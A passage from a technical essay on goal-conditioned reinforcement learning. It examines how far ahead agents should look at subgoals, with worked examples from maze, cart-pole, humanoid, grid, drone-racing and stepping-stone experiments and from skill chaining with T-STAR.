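The table gives averages over 50 training runs. A dash means that at least one run never reached 99% success.

| Measure | GCP-2 | Myopic agent | Final-goal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball: success rate | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Ball: steps to the goal | 334.9 | 510.0 | 546.1 |
| Ball: training steps to 99% success | 20,700 | 31,000 | – |
| Cart: success rate | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
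| Cart: return | 406.8 | 307.1 | 383.1 |
| Cart: training steps to 99% success | 53,000 | 23,600 | 100,300 |

The myopic agent almost always reached the final goal, and its success rate was nearly the same as GCP-2's. However, it took 52% longer than GCP-2 in the maze, and its return on the cart was about a quarter lower. A ball that hits a wall can roll away and carry on, unlike the car in the hallway.

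Only 2% of the final-goal agent's trips through the maze succeeded, which suggests that its average time of 546.1 steps mostly reflects failed trips. That average and the standard deviation of 27.7 between runs would result if one run in 50 reached the goal in about 350 steps and the other 49 counted as 550 steps, presumably the time limit. If that is the limit, the myopic agent's average of 510 steps is close to it, and some of its few failures may be trips that ran out of time.

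Serris and colleagues gave the final-goal agent a higher discount factor, 0.995, in these two tasks. This gives a distant goal more weight in the critic's value estimates. A reward of 1 that is 335 steps away, the average length of GCP-2's trips, is worth about 0.19 with a discount factor of 0.995, compared with about 0.03 with 0.99. The agent still failed in the maze.

The final-goal agent did much better on the cart, where the final target is easier to reach and the agent doesn't have to brake for the subgoals it ignores. The returns there exceed 100, so they must be undiscounted sums. Dividing each return by the success rate gives about 411 for GCP-2 and 412 for the final-goal agent. If failed trips earn almost nothing, these approximate the average returns of successful trips, so the two agents were probably about equally fast when they succeeded. If each step at the final target earns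 1, the myopic agent's lower return corresponds to roughly 100 fewer steps there.

The myopic agent learned the cart task in less than half as many steps as GCP-2. It has one goal input instead of two. Stopping at subgoals slows it down but is safe here, because a cart that can stay at a subgoal with its pole upright can usually go on to the next one. The agent also has a strong incentive to keep the pole up, since it would lose all the later rewards at its current goal if the pole fell. If training time mattered more than travel time, the myopic agent would be a reasonable choice for this task.

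In the maze, GCP-2 both learned and travelled faster. *A tale of two goals* states in its text that the myopic agent had the best sample efficiency in both tasks, but its results table shows this only for the cart.

In the 2025 preprint, Serris and colleagues report similar behaviour with another learning algorithm, TD3, and a different maze in which the ball had no speed limit. Their myopic agent also bounced off the walls and slowed down before each of the cart's subgoals. They measured travel time only over successful trips, so failures can't account for the difference in speed.

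### Letting part of the value through

The myopic agent in the maze ignores all value beyond a subgoal, while the GCP agents apply only the usual discount there. White's transition-based discounting also allows anything in between. Instead of one constant γ, each transition has its own discount, γ(s, a, s′), and the return is

R₁ + γ₁R₂ + γ₁γ₂R₃ + …

where γ₁ is the discount for the first transition, γ₂ for the second, and so on. A discount of 0 removes every later reward from the sum, because each of those rewards is multiplied by it. This gives the same return as a terminal state, although the agent can keep moving. In White's simplest example, an agent walks along a chain of three states and then returns to the start. Setting the discount to 0 for the return step turns this endless walk into a series of separate episodes.

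White calls a discount of 0 hard termination and a small positive discount soft termination. With soft termination, part of the value after a subtask still affects how the agent finishes it.

We can use the corner example to calculate how much value has to cross the boundary at the first subgoal. Let w be the share of the usual value that crosses, which corresponds to a discount of 0.99w on that transition. The fast approach is worth 0.99¹⁰ + w × 0.99⁵⁰, and the slow one is worth 0.99¹² + w × 0.99³⁷.

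| Share of later value, w | Fast approach | Slow approach | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard termination) | 0.904 | 0.886 | Fast |
| 0.1 | 0.965 | 0.955 | Fast |
| 0.5 | 1.207 | 1.231 | Slow |
| 1 (usual discount) | 1.509 | 1.576 | Slow |

The preference changes at a share of about 0.21. In White's taxi example, a boundary discount of 0.1 was enough to change the route, but with that value here, the ball would still rush into the corner. A designer who uses soft termination therefore has to choose a value that suits the task.

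Changing only the discount wouldn't correct the myopic agent on the cart. A discount of 0 at each goal would remove the reward for staying, but the cart would then rush to its targets as the ball does, including the final one, where it should stop. The agent would also lose no reward if the pole fell just after the cart arrived. The agent needs an objective in which the goal changes on arrival, and an input that distinguishes a subgoal from the final goal.

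White also ran the taxi for 100 steps at a time and averaged the results over 5,000 runs. The taxi completed almost as many pick-ups and drop-offs with hard termination (7.73) as with soft termination (7.74), but its turning cost was about 5% higher (5.83 versus 5.54). As with the ball and the cart, the short-sighted objective barely affected how often the agent succeeded but made its behaviour less efficient.

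Removing the boundaries altogether worked worse. With a constant discount of 0.99, the taxi completed almost no trips, and the best constant discount tested, 0.8, gave 7.34. In theory, a taxi trained with a high constant discount should also take into account which way it faces at the pick-up. White attributes the failure to numerical imprecision, because small differences in the penalty for turning are hard to detect in a long sum of mostly negative rewards. She suggests that dividing a task into subgoals could make them easier to detect.

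## A walking humanoid and a small grid: how many goals to prepare for

In theory, preparing for more of its route gives an agent more chances to avoid a bad arrival. Serris and colleagues compared GCP-N agents, whose second goal is the N-th goal of the current plan, for N = 2, 3 and 4, with GCP-final, whose second goal is the destination. Looking further ahead never helped in their main experiments, and it did the most harm in the hardest task, controlling a walking humanoid. But they built a small grid in which any agent that prepares for fewer than four goals gets trapped.

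### The humanoid

In GC-Humanoid-Walk, a simulated two-legged robot must walk to a target in an empty arena. It starts at the centre, facing the target. Each goal is a position relative to the robot, and the robot reaches it when its torso is within 0.1 of that point. The planner places subgoals at equal intervals on the straight line to the target. Training targets lie anywhere in a square that extends 5 units from the centre in each direction, and the test uses 16 fixed targets.

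The episode ends with a penalty of 10 if the torso's height leaves the range from 1 to 2, as it does in a fall. Reaching the final goal doesn't end the episode, so the robot has to remain standing there, much as the cart has to stay at its target with the pole up.

In images of a trained myopic agent, the robot reaches its first goal with a very wide step and then loses its balance. GCP-2 reaches the same goal in a posture that lets it walk on to the second.

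As on the cart, the myopic agent has a reason to stay upright at its current goal, but its objective doesn't include walking on to the next one. A wide stance may be good enough to hold the torso over one spot but a poor position for taking the next step. The images illustrate this failure but don't show how often a wide step causes it.

Over 50 training runs, GCP-2 reached 46% of the test targets on average. The myopic agent and the final-goal agent reached none.

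### Two goals, three, four or all of them

The table compares the four versions of GCP in all four environments, again over 50 runs. A dash means that at least one run never reached 99% success.

| Measure | GCP-2 | GCP-3 | GCP-4 | GCP-final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in hallway: success rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Car in hallway: training steps to 99% | 63,400 | 86,300 | 120,300 | 124,700 |
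| Ball in maze: success rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Ball in maze: training steps to 99% | 20,700 | 25,600 | 26,900 | 49,700 |
| Pole on cart: success rate | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pole on cart: training steps to 99% | 53,000 | – | – | – |
| Walking humanoid: success rate | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

A longer lookahead mainly slowed learning in the hallway and the maze, but on the cart and the humanoid it also lowered the success rate. Success on the humanoid rises from 0.00 with one goal to 0.46 with two, then falls to 0.18 with three. The one-goal agent, GCP-1, does poorly because it would receive the current goal twice, which makes it similar to the myopic agent.

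The paper gives two different results for GCP-final in the ball maze. In the comparison of lookaheads, it has a success rate of 0.94 and takes 49,700 steps to reach 99%. In the relabelling experiment, what should be the same agent has a success rate of 1.00 and takes 31,200 steps. The paper doesn't explain the difference. GCP-final learned more slowly than GCP-2 on either step count, but the lower success rate is weak evidence that it also performed worse. Every run in the lookahead comparison reached 99% at some point, so the average of 0.94 must come from runs that later got worse.

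Preparing for two goals also worked best for the humanoid, which is far more complex than the three tasks in the 2025 preprint. In that preprint, Serris and colleagues had warned that two goals might not be enough in more complex environments, which they left for future work.

Two goals may still not be enough for the humanoid. GCP-2 failed on more than half of the targets, and the experiment doesn't show which failures came from GCP-2's short lookahead and which came from incomplete learning.

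### A critic that loses track of distant goals

An agent can prepare for a distant goal only if its critic has learned how present actions affect the chance of reaching that goal. Serris and colleagues tested this in the hallway by comparing the critic's estimates with the returns the agents earned. The environment has no randomness, and a trained agent's behaviour hardly varies, so the return from one trip is a good measure of the true value.

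The gap between estimate and return grew as N increased. Serris and colleagues conclude, as in the preprint, that the reward had spread back from only the first few goals of each plan. If so, the agent receives the more distant goal as an input but has learned little about how to prepare for it.

They also tracked the critic's estimate for the starting state during one training run of each agent. The estimate matched the agent's actual performance sooner when N was smaller. GCP-final's estimate had still not caught up after 150,000 steps, although by then the agent reliably reached the next five goals. Poor estimates of distant rewards therefore matter little in the hallway, where the car needs to prepare only for the next turn or two.

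Such errors are common in critics that learn each estimate from the next one. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect in a combination-lock task. The agent moves along a line of states, each with one correct action out of two, and a wrong action sends it back to the start. One learner updated its estimate from the state one step later. The other used the rewards over 64 steps and the estimate after them, so errors passed through far fewer updates.

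Both learners matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. The training data covered the whole task evenly, so a shortage of distant examples can't explain this. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all.

The GCP agents also learn from one-step targets, so distant rewards affect their early estimates only after many updates. Multi-step targets might help GCP-final, but Serris and colleagues didn't test them.

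### Too few examples of distant pairs

Relabelled goals are closer on average than the original final goals. This suits GCP-2, which mostly needs to learn about nearby pairs of goals. But GCP-final has to act on pairs whose second goal may be at the far end of the maze, and relabelling supplies few examples with goals that far away.

GCP-final also has to handle a wider range of second goals than GCP-2. The humanoid's planner spaces goals evenly along a line, so GCP-2's second goals vary much less in distance. GCP-final therefore has to generalise over more combinations of inputs, with fewer useful examples of many of them.

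Zhou and colleagues found another possible drawback of training on distant goals. They measured how strongly a policy's action responded to small changes in its goal input. Policies trained on farther goals responded less to the goal and more to the present state, even when the goal was near. Mixing in unrelated goals had the same effect. These policies received one goal and learned from fixed datasets, so the result may not apply directly to GCP-final, which still receives the current goal as a separate input. But it suggests that an uninformative distant goal can change how a network uses its inputs in general.

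### When the last goal is a place to stay

These explanations don't directly account for why a longer lookahead lowered the final success rate on the cart and the humanoid but mostly just slowed learning in the other two tasks. One possible reason is that the cart and the humanoid have to stay at their final goal.

Suppose the humanoid's goals are 20 steps apart. At its discount factor of 0.98, standing at the last goal indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 on arrival. GCP-2's training treats the second goal as the last one, so a successful trip through both is worth

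0.98²⁰ + 50 × 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.7 + 22.3 = 23.0

If the last goal is farther away, the agent collects a few more rewards of 1 on the way, but the large reward for standing shrinks. The table shows this effect and the loss from wasting one step at the start, which is 2% of the total value.

| Position of the last goal in the plan | Value of a successful trip | Loss from one wasted step |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 23.0 | 0.46 |
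| 3rd | 16.0 | 0.32 |
| 4th | 11.3 | 0.23 |
| 10th | 2.8 | 0.06 |

When the last goal is farther away, good and bad actions differ less in value, so the critic's errors can more easily hide the difference. This problem doesn't arise in the hallway and the ball maze, because adding goals there increases the value of a successful trip. Each goal in those tasks is worth only 1, including the final one, which ends the episode.

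A higher discount factor would reduce the decline. Standing at a goal 200 steps away is worth about 73 with a discount factor of 0.995, compared with 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.98. Serris and colleagues used 0.995 for the final-goal agent on the humanoid, but not for GCP-final. The final-goal agent still failed completely, so a higher discount factor wouldn't necessarily have made GCP-final succeed.

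### Longer training

If distant goals are only slower to learn, the longer lookahead should catch up with more experience. This apparently happened in the ball maze when Serris and colleagues trained GCP-2 and GCP-final for 10 million steps, about 200 times as many as GCP-final had needed to reach 99% success. Both then performed similarly, although GCP-final varied more between runs.

They compared travel times because success rates no longer separated the agents. For each of ten runs per method, they averaged the time to the goal over the last 20 evaluations. A test for a difference between the two methods gave p = 0.73, so chance alone could easily have produced the observed gap. With so few runs, the test could have missed a small difference, but there is no sign that GCP-final's extra information made it faster in the end, even though planning several turns ahead could in principle help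 the ball choose its speed.

Serris and colleagues trained GCP-2 and GCP-3 on the humanoid for 20 million steps. Neither had levelled off by then, but the researchers lacked the computing power to continue, so the best lookahead for a fully trained humanoid is unknown. They suggest that an agent may need to plan further ahead to run efficiently towards a distant target, but they saw no advantage from doing so in the policies they trained.

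Serris and colleagues also tried to learn more from the same experience by doubling the number of network updates per step on the humanoid, but GCP-2 did no better and GCP-3 did worse. Frequent updates can make Soft Actor-Critic overestimate values and become unstable, and other researchers have combined several critics to prevent this. Serris and colleagues used the standard algorithm, so extra updates might still help with a more stable version.

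### Estimating each goal separately

A later method suggests that the trouble with long lookaheads comes at least partly from how the critic learns. In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, Serris and colleagues rewarded an agent for every goal in its plan and succeeded on two simulated walking tasks. The policy receives only the final goal, f, and needs no planner after training. During training, the critic estimates the value of each goal g in the plan separately, and the policy maximises the sum:

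V(s, plan, f) = Σ V(s, g, f)

Each term is the discounted reward for reaching g while the agent heads for f, with at most one reward per term. After a fall, no term can gain any more reward. Suppose a one-legged robot can lunge to its first goal in 10 steps and fall, or hop steadily and reach five goals at intervals of 15 steps. At the method's discount factor of 0.99, the lunge is worth 0.90 and the steady route is worth 0.86 + 0.74 + 0.64 + 0.55 + 0.47 = 3.25. The agent therefore has a reason to be balanced when it reaches the first goal, although no term rewards balance directly.

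In practice, an agent trained to imitate its own actions for an intermediate goal jumped towards the target and fell. The new method avoided this on the one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. A simpler method, which gave the agent a bonus whenever its remaining plan got shorter, did slightly better on these two tasks but worse on the ant.

These robots had about five goals left in their plans on average, so an objective that covers the whole route can work for legged robots. However, the simulation is two-dimensional, so they can't fall sideways. The episode also ends at the final goal, so they don't have to stop and stand. Serris and colleagues didn't test the method on the humanoid or compare it with GCP-2.

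The choice of training goals mattered here as well. When the critic's intermediate goals were positions the agent reached later, as in ordinary relabelling, the agent learned only the ball maze. Training on the planner's own goals worked much better, because the policy uses the values of those goals. This is further evidence that relabelling can fail to train a critic to estimate the values a long plan requires. Training on the planner's goals takes more computation, since the critic has to learn a value for every remaining goal at each sampled step.

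### A grid with one way through

All of these results concern what agents manage to learn. To show what a short lookahead can cost even with perfect learning, Serris and colleagues designed a grid with 14 cells. The agent starts at (0, 0), where the first number is the column and the second is the row. It can move up only in column 0, and once it leaves that column it can only move right or wait. Each row is a dead end one column longer than the row below:

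| Row | Cells from left to right |
|---|---|
| 3 | (0,3) → (1,3) → (2,3) → (3,3) → (4,3) |
| 2 | (0,2) → (1,2) → (2,2) → (3,2) |
| 1 | (0,1) → (1,1) → (2,1) |
| 0 | (0,0) → (1,0) |

A goal specifies only the column. To reach column 4, the planner gives the agent the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Like the car's heading in the hallway, the row isn't part of the goal, but it determines where the agent can go next.

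GCP-2 starts with goals 1 and 2. Row 0 doesn't reach column 2, so the agent moves up to (0, 1) and then right to (1, 1), where it collects its first reward. Its goals change to 2 and 3, but it can no longer reach column 3. It moves to (2, 1) and collects the reward there. Its goals then become 3 and 4, and it can only wait.

The agent makes the best possible choice for its two goals at every step. Replanning can't help, because the planner still sets columns 3 and 4 as the goals and the agent can't return to column 0. GCP-3 gets one column further by taking row 2, then gets stuck at (3, 2). Only GCP-4 moves up three times and follows row 3 to the end.

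The values of the four rows show why. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the episode ends when the agent reaches its last goal. An agent that takes row y moves up y times and then reaches a new column with each move. Row 1 is therefore worth 0.9² + 0.9³ = 1.54 if both of its columns count. The table gives each row's value when the critic counts the first N goals.

| Row | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
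|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.90** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.81 | **1.54** | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.39 | **1.98** | 1.98 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.25 | 1.78 | **2.26** |

Each agent chooses the shortest row that contains all the goals it counts, because going higher would delay its rewards without adding any. A designer can make any fixed N fail by adding rows and columns. So looking two goals ahead can't be a general rule, even though it worked in the four environments.

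In the grid, unlike in those environments, the agent makes its only real choice in column 0, before it reaches any goal, and can't correct it afterwards. In the hallway, a car that leaves one junction in a good position can use the next stretch of corridor to prepare for the following turn, so GCP-2 can handle a long route if each stretch leaves enough room for this.

### When counting every goal still fails

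Even counting all four goals doesn't guarantee success in the grid. Compared with row 2, row 3 delays the first three rewards by one step and adds a fourth. The agent prefers it only if

γ⁴ + γ⁵ + γ⁶ + γ⁷ > γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵

which simplifies to γ³(1 + γ) > 1. This holds only if γ is above about 0.82. At a discount factor of 0.8, row 2 is worth 1.25 and row 3 is worth 1.21, so GCP-4 takes the dead end and never reaches column 4. This is the same kind of limit as the one on worthwhile detours in the hallway.

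Larger grids require higher discount factors, because row y is worth more than the row below it only if γʸ(1 + γ) > 1. At γ = 0.9, this holds up to row 6, which ends at column 7. If the destination is column 8, an agent that counts every goal on the route will still stop one column short. At γ = 0.98, the first destination it fails to reach is column 35.

An agent that is rewarded only at the destination doesn't have this problem. In the original grid, only row 3 gives it any reward, so row 3 is the best choice at any discount factor above zero. Rewards for intermediate goals make long routes easier to learn, but they also give the agent reward for progress along a dead end. An agent could easily learn a grid this small without them, but on the humanoid, the agent that relied on the final reward alone never reached a test target.

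Serris and colleagues propose that future agents adapt N to the route and look further ahead only where they need to. This could be hard. In the grid, the agent would have to recognise in column 0 that its choice of row matters four goals later, but a critic that counts only two goals provides no information about this.

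## Racing drones and stepping stones: seeing the next two targets

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates, and a walker on stepping stones has to land on one stone after another. In both tasks, the body carries its momentum from each target to the next, so a fast or unbalanced arrival can make the next target harder to reach. Engineers who train policies for these tasks have to decide how many upcoming targets to include in the input. Many have chosen two, but the policy for a drone that beat human champions received only one.

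Unlike the myopic agents in earlier sections, these policies train in episodes that continue past each target, so their return includes rewards from later targets. Their performance therefore shows how well an agent can prepare for targets that it is rewarded for reaching but that are missing from its input.

### One, two or three gates

A quadrotor steers by tilting, so its thrust must both hold it up and turn it. If its thrust is four times its weight, its tightest level turn at 60 km/h has a radius of about 7 metres. Race gates can be little more than 10 metres apart, so the drone often has to start turning for the next gate before it has passed the current one.

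Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in simulation that receives the drone's velocity, acceleration, orientation and rate of rotation, but not its position on the track. It also receives the relative positions of the next N gates. The main part of the reward is the drone's progress at each step:

r = s(p′) − s(p)

Here p and p′ are the drone's positions before and after the step, and s measures how far a position lies along the straight line from the last gate to the next. Over a whole leg, these rewards add up to roughly the distance between the gates. Hitting a gate incurs a penalty and ends the episode. After a successful pass, the episode continues and the reward measures progress along the line to the next gate. A drone that passes one gate in a state that makes it crash into the next therefore loses all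 the progress it could have made afterwards.

Early in training, most flights end in a crash, so Song and colleagues start drones hovering at points all around the track. Once the policy passes gates reliably, they start drones from states recorded in earlier flights, because hovering is a poor starting state in places where the drone should be moving fast. As in DCIL, the agent can practise later targets before it can reach them from the starting position.

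They compared policies that received one, two or three gates as input on a track with 11 gates. One set of policies trained on a fixed layout. The other set trained on layouts where the position and direction of every gate varied at random, and was tested on 1,000 new layouts.

| Gates in the input | Lap time on the fixed track (seconds) | Crashes with displaced gates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.20 | 23.0 |
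| 2 | 8.14 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.16 | 2.3 |

On the fixed track, the policy that observed only the next gate was less than 1% slower than the others. When the gates were displaced, it crashed about nine times as often as the policy that observed the next two. Observing a third gate made no clear difference, since the drop from 25 crashes to 23 could easily be chance.

The one-gate policy's objective includes later goals, but its input contains only the current one. The hallway experiments did not include this combination. The policy does well here as long as what comes after each gate never changes.

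Song and colleagues similarly explain the fixed-track result by saying that the policy can fit the layout without any information beyond the next gate. This is plausible even though the input doesn't include the drone's position. On a fixed track, the drone reaches a given gate at much the same speed and angle on every lap, which can be enough to tell the gates apart.

Showing the policy the next two gates also worked on tracks that it couldn't have memorised. Song and colleagues trained a two-gate policy on random tracks that became harder as it improved, with an extra reward for passing close to the centre of each gate. It crashed on only 26 of 1,000 unseen tracks.

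### A champion that receives one gate

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions on a 75-metre track with seven gates. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Its policy receives only the next gate, as the relative positions of the gate's four corners.

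Swift's objective is a return that covers many gates, not just that one. The reward is mainly for progress towards whichever gate is next, and training episodes last 1,500 steps unless the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted area.

The policy also receives an estimate of the drone's own position. Together with the relative positions of the corners, this determines where the gate is on the track, and so which of the seven it is. Because the gates always come in the same order, the input also determines every gate that follows. DCIL-II needed an index to identify the next goal, but Swift can infer it from the track layout it has in effect memorised.

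If this explanation is right, moving the gates between flights should harm Swift much more than a version that receives the next two gates. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test this, so the main evidence comes from the displaced gates in Song's experiment. A fixed track could also cause trouble if it passed through the same gate twice and turned a different way each time, like the repeated junction in the DCIL-II example.

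According to Kaufmann and colleagues, human pilots plan up to one gate ahead. The researchers suggest that Swift optimises its flight over a longer period, even though it receives information about only one gate at a time, because its value function includes later rewards. Their example is the split-S, a descending half-loop through two gates, one above the other. The human pilots were faster at the beginning and end of this manoeuvre but slower overall. However, Swift's shorter reaction delay (40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots) could also help it make tighter turns.

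Racing policies from 2026 still differ in how many gates they receive as input. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulated drone on a fixed figure-eight course with 12 gates. Like Swift, its policy receives the drone's global position and only the current gate. The episode continues past each gate unless the drone crashes, flies too high or too low, or takes more than 7 seconds to reach the next one.

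The competition-winning policy in *MonoRace* (2026) receives the drone's position only relative to the current gate. It also receives the relative position and direction of the next gate. Without that second gate, similar approaches to two different gates would give the policy the same input, even on a fixed track. The second gate provides some of the information that Swift gets from its global position.

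### Stepping stones

In stepping-stone tasks, researchers usually generate the route at random so that the policy can't memorise what comes next. In *ALLSTEPS*, Xie, Ling and colleagues (2020) trained three simulated characters to cross such routes: a humanoid, the robot Cassie and a character with different body proportions. The policy receives the positions of the next two stones. When a foot lands on the first, the second becomes the first and a new stone becomes the second. The episode continues after each landing and ends if the character falls.

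Xie and colleagues chose two stones because earlier work had found that two was better than one and that looking further ahead might bring little benefit. They didn't compare different numbers themselves. The return also includes rewards from later stones, but their positions are random and not in the input, so the policy can prepare for them only in a general way, such as by landing in balance.

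Even when the return includes rewards from later stones, the agent has to reach some of those stones to learn their value. When Xie and colleagues trained on the full range of difficult stones from the start, the humanoid learned to stand on the first stone and collect a bonus for staying upright. When the stones became harder gradually, it learned to cross them. A later version, which also received the tilt of each stone, completed all ten test routes of 50 stones.

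The critics' estimates suggest that the humanoid used both stones but Cassie used only the first. Xie and colleagues think this may be because a clock fixes the timing of Cassie's steps. The humanoid can vary its timing, which makes information about the second stone more useful to it. It steps quickly down consecutive descending stones and takes other combinations more slowly. Another possible reason is that Cassie's training began with imitation of a fixed walking cycle.

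Montenegro, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Steps*, also combine a fixed clock with a single upcoming foothold. They trained a policy to place a humanoid robot's feet on requested spots and ran it on a real Booster T1. The policy receives a target for each foot, but the standing foot's target is always its current position, so only the other foot's target gives information about the route. A new target appears each time the feet swap roles.

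Montenegro and colleagues measure the target from the standing foot so that it stays constant during a step and the robot doesn't need a precise estimate of its own location. DeepLoco, an earlier system that ran only in simulation, received the next two steps relative to the body, which would require such an estimate on a real robot.

The policy can also learn roughly where the foothold it isn't shown will be, much as a drone can learn a fixed track, because each training episode has one general walking direction and each new target deviates from it only within set limits. This may help explain why showing the policy one foothold is enough. Routes with sudden changes of direction would probably be a harder test.

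### Looking at the ground two steps ahead

In *Watch Your Step*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a humanoid information about the terrain instead of fixed targets. A small network predicts the robot's next two footholds from its movement and the requested speed. The walking policy receives the height of the ground in a 35-centimetre square around each predicted foothold and can still adjust its steps to the terrain there. This reduces the terrain input from 693 numbers to 102. The policy reached a given level of difficulty with about a third of the training needed by a policy with the complete map, and it also worked on a real Unitree G1.

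Heyrman and colleagues report that the two-foothold policy also did better than policies given the complete map, both where footholds were sparse, including in narrow walled corridors, and on terrain it hadn't trained on. It matched a policy that learns which parts of the map to attend to, which needed several times the resources to train. These comparisons show the benefit of leaving out ground the robot won't step on, but they don't show whether two footholds are better than one or three.

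Work on a conventional footstep planner suggests that crossing difficult ground can require planning further ahead. *Perceptive Variable-Timing Footstep Planning for Humanoid Locomotion on Disconnected Footholds* (2026) reports that shorter previews made it harder to find a feasible path over separated footholds. In one crossing, the robot stepped back before a large gap, which helped it keep its balance. On the most constrained terrain, a planner with a fixed step duration could hardly find a workable sequence of steps.

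### How far ahead people look

A person walking over rocks also has to arrive at each foothold ready for the next. During a step, the body swings over the standing leg like an upside-down pendulum, and its initial speed and direction largely determine where it goes. Changing course mid-step takes extra muscular effort. *The critical phase for visual control of human walking over complex terrain* (2017) proposes that walkers use vision to put the body in a suitable state before each step begins.

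In *Visual control of precise foot placement when walking over complex terrain*, Matthis, Barton and Fajen (2013) tested when people need this information by having volunteers walk across irregularly spaced targets that disappeared at different moments. Accuracy fell sharply if a target vanished before the foot left the ground for that step, but didn't suffer if it vanished while the person was already stepping to it.

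People therefore need to see a target during the step before it, when it is still the second target in line. An earlier experiment by the same group points to the same distance. People who could see only two step lengths ahead walked as efficiently as people with unrestricted vision (Matthis, 2014, *Visual control of foot placement when walking over complex terrain*).

The laboratory targets and obstacles were patches of light on a flat floor. Matthis, Yates and Hayhoe (2018), in *Gaze and the Control of Foot Placement When Walking in Natural Terrain*, recorded the eye and body movements of six people walking on a flat trail, a moderately rocky trail and a very rocky creek bed. The table compares the two rocky routes.

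| Measure | Moderately rocky | Very rocky |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze near the second upcoming foothold | 34.8% | 27.6% |
| Gaze near the third upcoming foothold | 18.3% | 24.5% |
| Walking speed (metres per second) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Straightness of the path (1 = straight line) | 0.82 | 0.59 |

In the creek bed, people looked at the third foothold almost as often as the second. Matthis and colleagues suggest that the walkers were checking that the second foothold wouldn't leave them without a good third one. The timing of their gaze supports this. During the first half of a step they looked mainly at the second foothold, and during the second half they looked equally at the second and third.

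This is the kind of trap that caught the two-goal agent in the grid, and people seem to avoid it by looking further ahead where the terrain requires it. Serris and colleagues propose much the same for future agents. But where people look is weaker evidence of what they need to see than the results with disappearing targets, because people may look at footholds they could manage without seeing.

People looked about 1.5 seconds ahead on all three routes. On the flat trail they walked at 1.38 metres per second, so they looked about 2.1 metres ahead, compared with 1.3 metres in the creek bed. Matthis and colleagues suggest that people slow down on difficult ground because they need time to gather information about the path. A robot with a complete map wouldn't have this reason to slow down.

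Changes in height may call for more preparation. Darici, Temeltas and Kuo (2020), in *Anticipatory Control of Momentum for Bipedal Walking on Uneven Terrain*, calculated the most economical way for a simple walking model to climb a raised step without losing time. The model starts speeding up several footfalls before the step because it will lose momentum on the way up. The laboratory experiments couldn't reveal this need because their floor was flat. People can also avoid some climbs. Muller, Bonnen and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of foothold selection during locomotion using terrain reconstruction*, found that walkers plan ahead to choose flatter paths.

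## Robot skills trained separately: shaping where each one ends

A racing drone flies the whole course with one policy, and its return includes the rewards for later gates. Engineers who teach robots to assemble furniture often train a separate policy for each step, since attaching a single part can take hundreds of actions. At run time, each policy starts wherever the previous one stopped. If the robot attaches one table leg but knocks the next leg across the work surface, the next policy starts from a layout that never occurred in its training.

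When each skill has its own policy, engineers can fix the chaining problem by training the next skill to work from more states, or by training the skill before it to end in states from which the next skill is more likely to succeed.

### Options and chains of skills

Researchers often describe a skill as an option, which has three parts:

- a starting set, the states in which the agent can use the skill (the usual term is initiation set)
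- a policy for choosing actions while the skill runs
- a stopping condition

*Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (Konidaris and Barto, 2009) introduced a method that builds options backwards from the goal. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal, then trains a classifier on its successes and failures to recognise the option's starting set. This set becomes the target of a second option, whose starting set becomes the target of a third, and so on until one of the sets contains the agent's initial state.

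They tested the method in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles and into a hole by changing its velocity in small steps. Over 100 runs, agents with skill chaining did significantly better than agents without options by 50 episodes, and found consistently good solutions by 250. The starting sets depended on the ball's velocity as well as its position, so a ball moving too fast for the next option could fall outside the target. The previous option would then receive no completion bonus.

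But every state inside the target earns the same bonus, even if the next skill always succeeds from one state and succeeds only 60% of the time from another. *Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining* (Bagaria and Konidaris, 2020) extended the method to simulated robots with neural networks. It acknowledged that, as a result, simply running the skills in order gives a solution that is only recursively optimal, like that of the robot that takes the nearest door in Dietterich's example. The agent can also take single actions instead of using a skill, and it chooses between the two using only the task's own reward, so in principle it can still find the best route. It beat HAC, the method that tests its subgoals, on four of five tasks and matched it on the fifth.

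### Why widening can run away

Skill chaining discovers the steps of a task as it learns, but in furniture assembly the designer usually fixes them in advance. The simplest way to make the skills connect is then to widen the set of states from which each one can start. Policy sequencing, which Clegg and colleagues developed in 2018 for simulated characters getting dressed, does this by continuing to train each skill from the states where the previous one ended.

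A skill that starts from more states may also end in more states, and the next skill then has to handle them all. Suppose loose parts start within 2 cm of their usual places and each step doubles this range. The second skill has to handle displacements of 4 cm, the third 8 cm and the fourth 16 cm. Starting from more states is harmless if the skill still ends in much the same state each time, but a robot arm that keeps bumping into loose parts tends to turn similar starts into different endings.

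*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called T-STAR. It widens the range of states each skill can start from, and narrows the range each skill ends in by rewarding it for ending in states that suit the next skill.

### How T-STAR rewards an ending

For each skill i after the first, T-STAR trains a discriminator Dᵢ, a network that takes a state and learns to output 1 for states from which skill i has succeeded and 0 for states in which skill i − 1 has ended. Training minimises the sum of two averages:

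- (Dᵢ(s) − 1)² over the successful starts of skill i
- Dᵢ(s)² over the endings of skill i − 1

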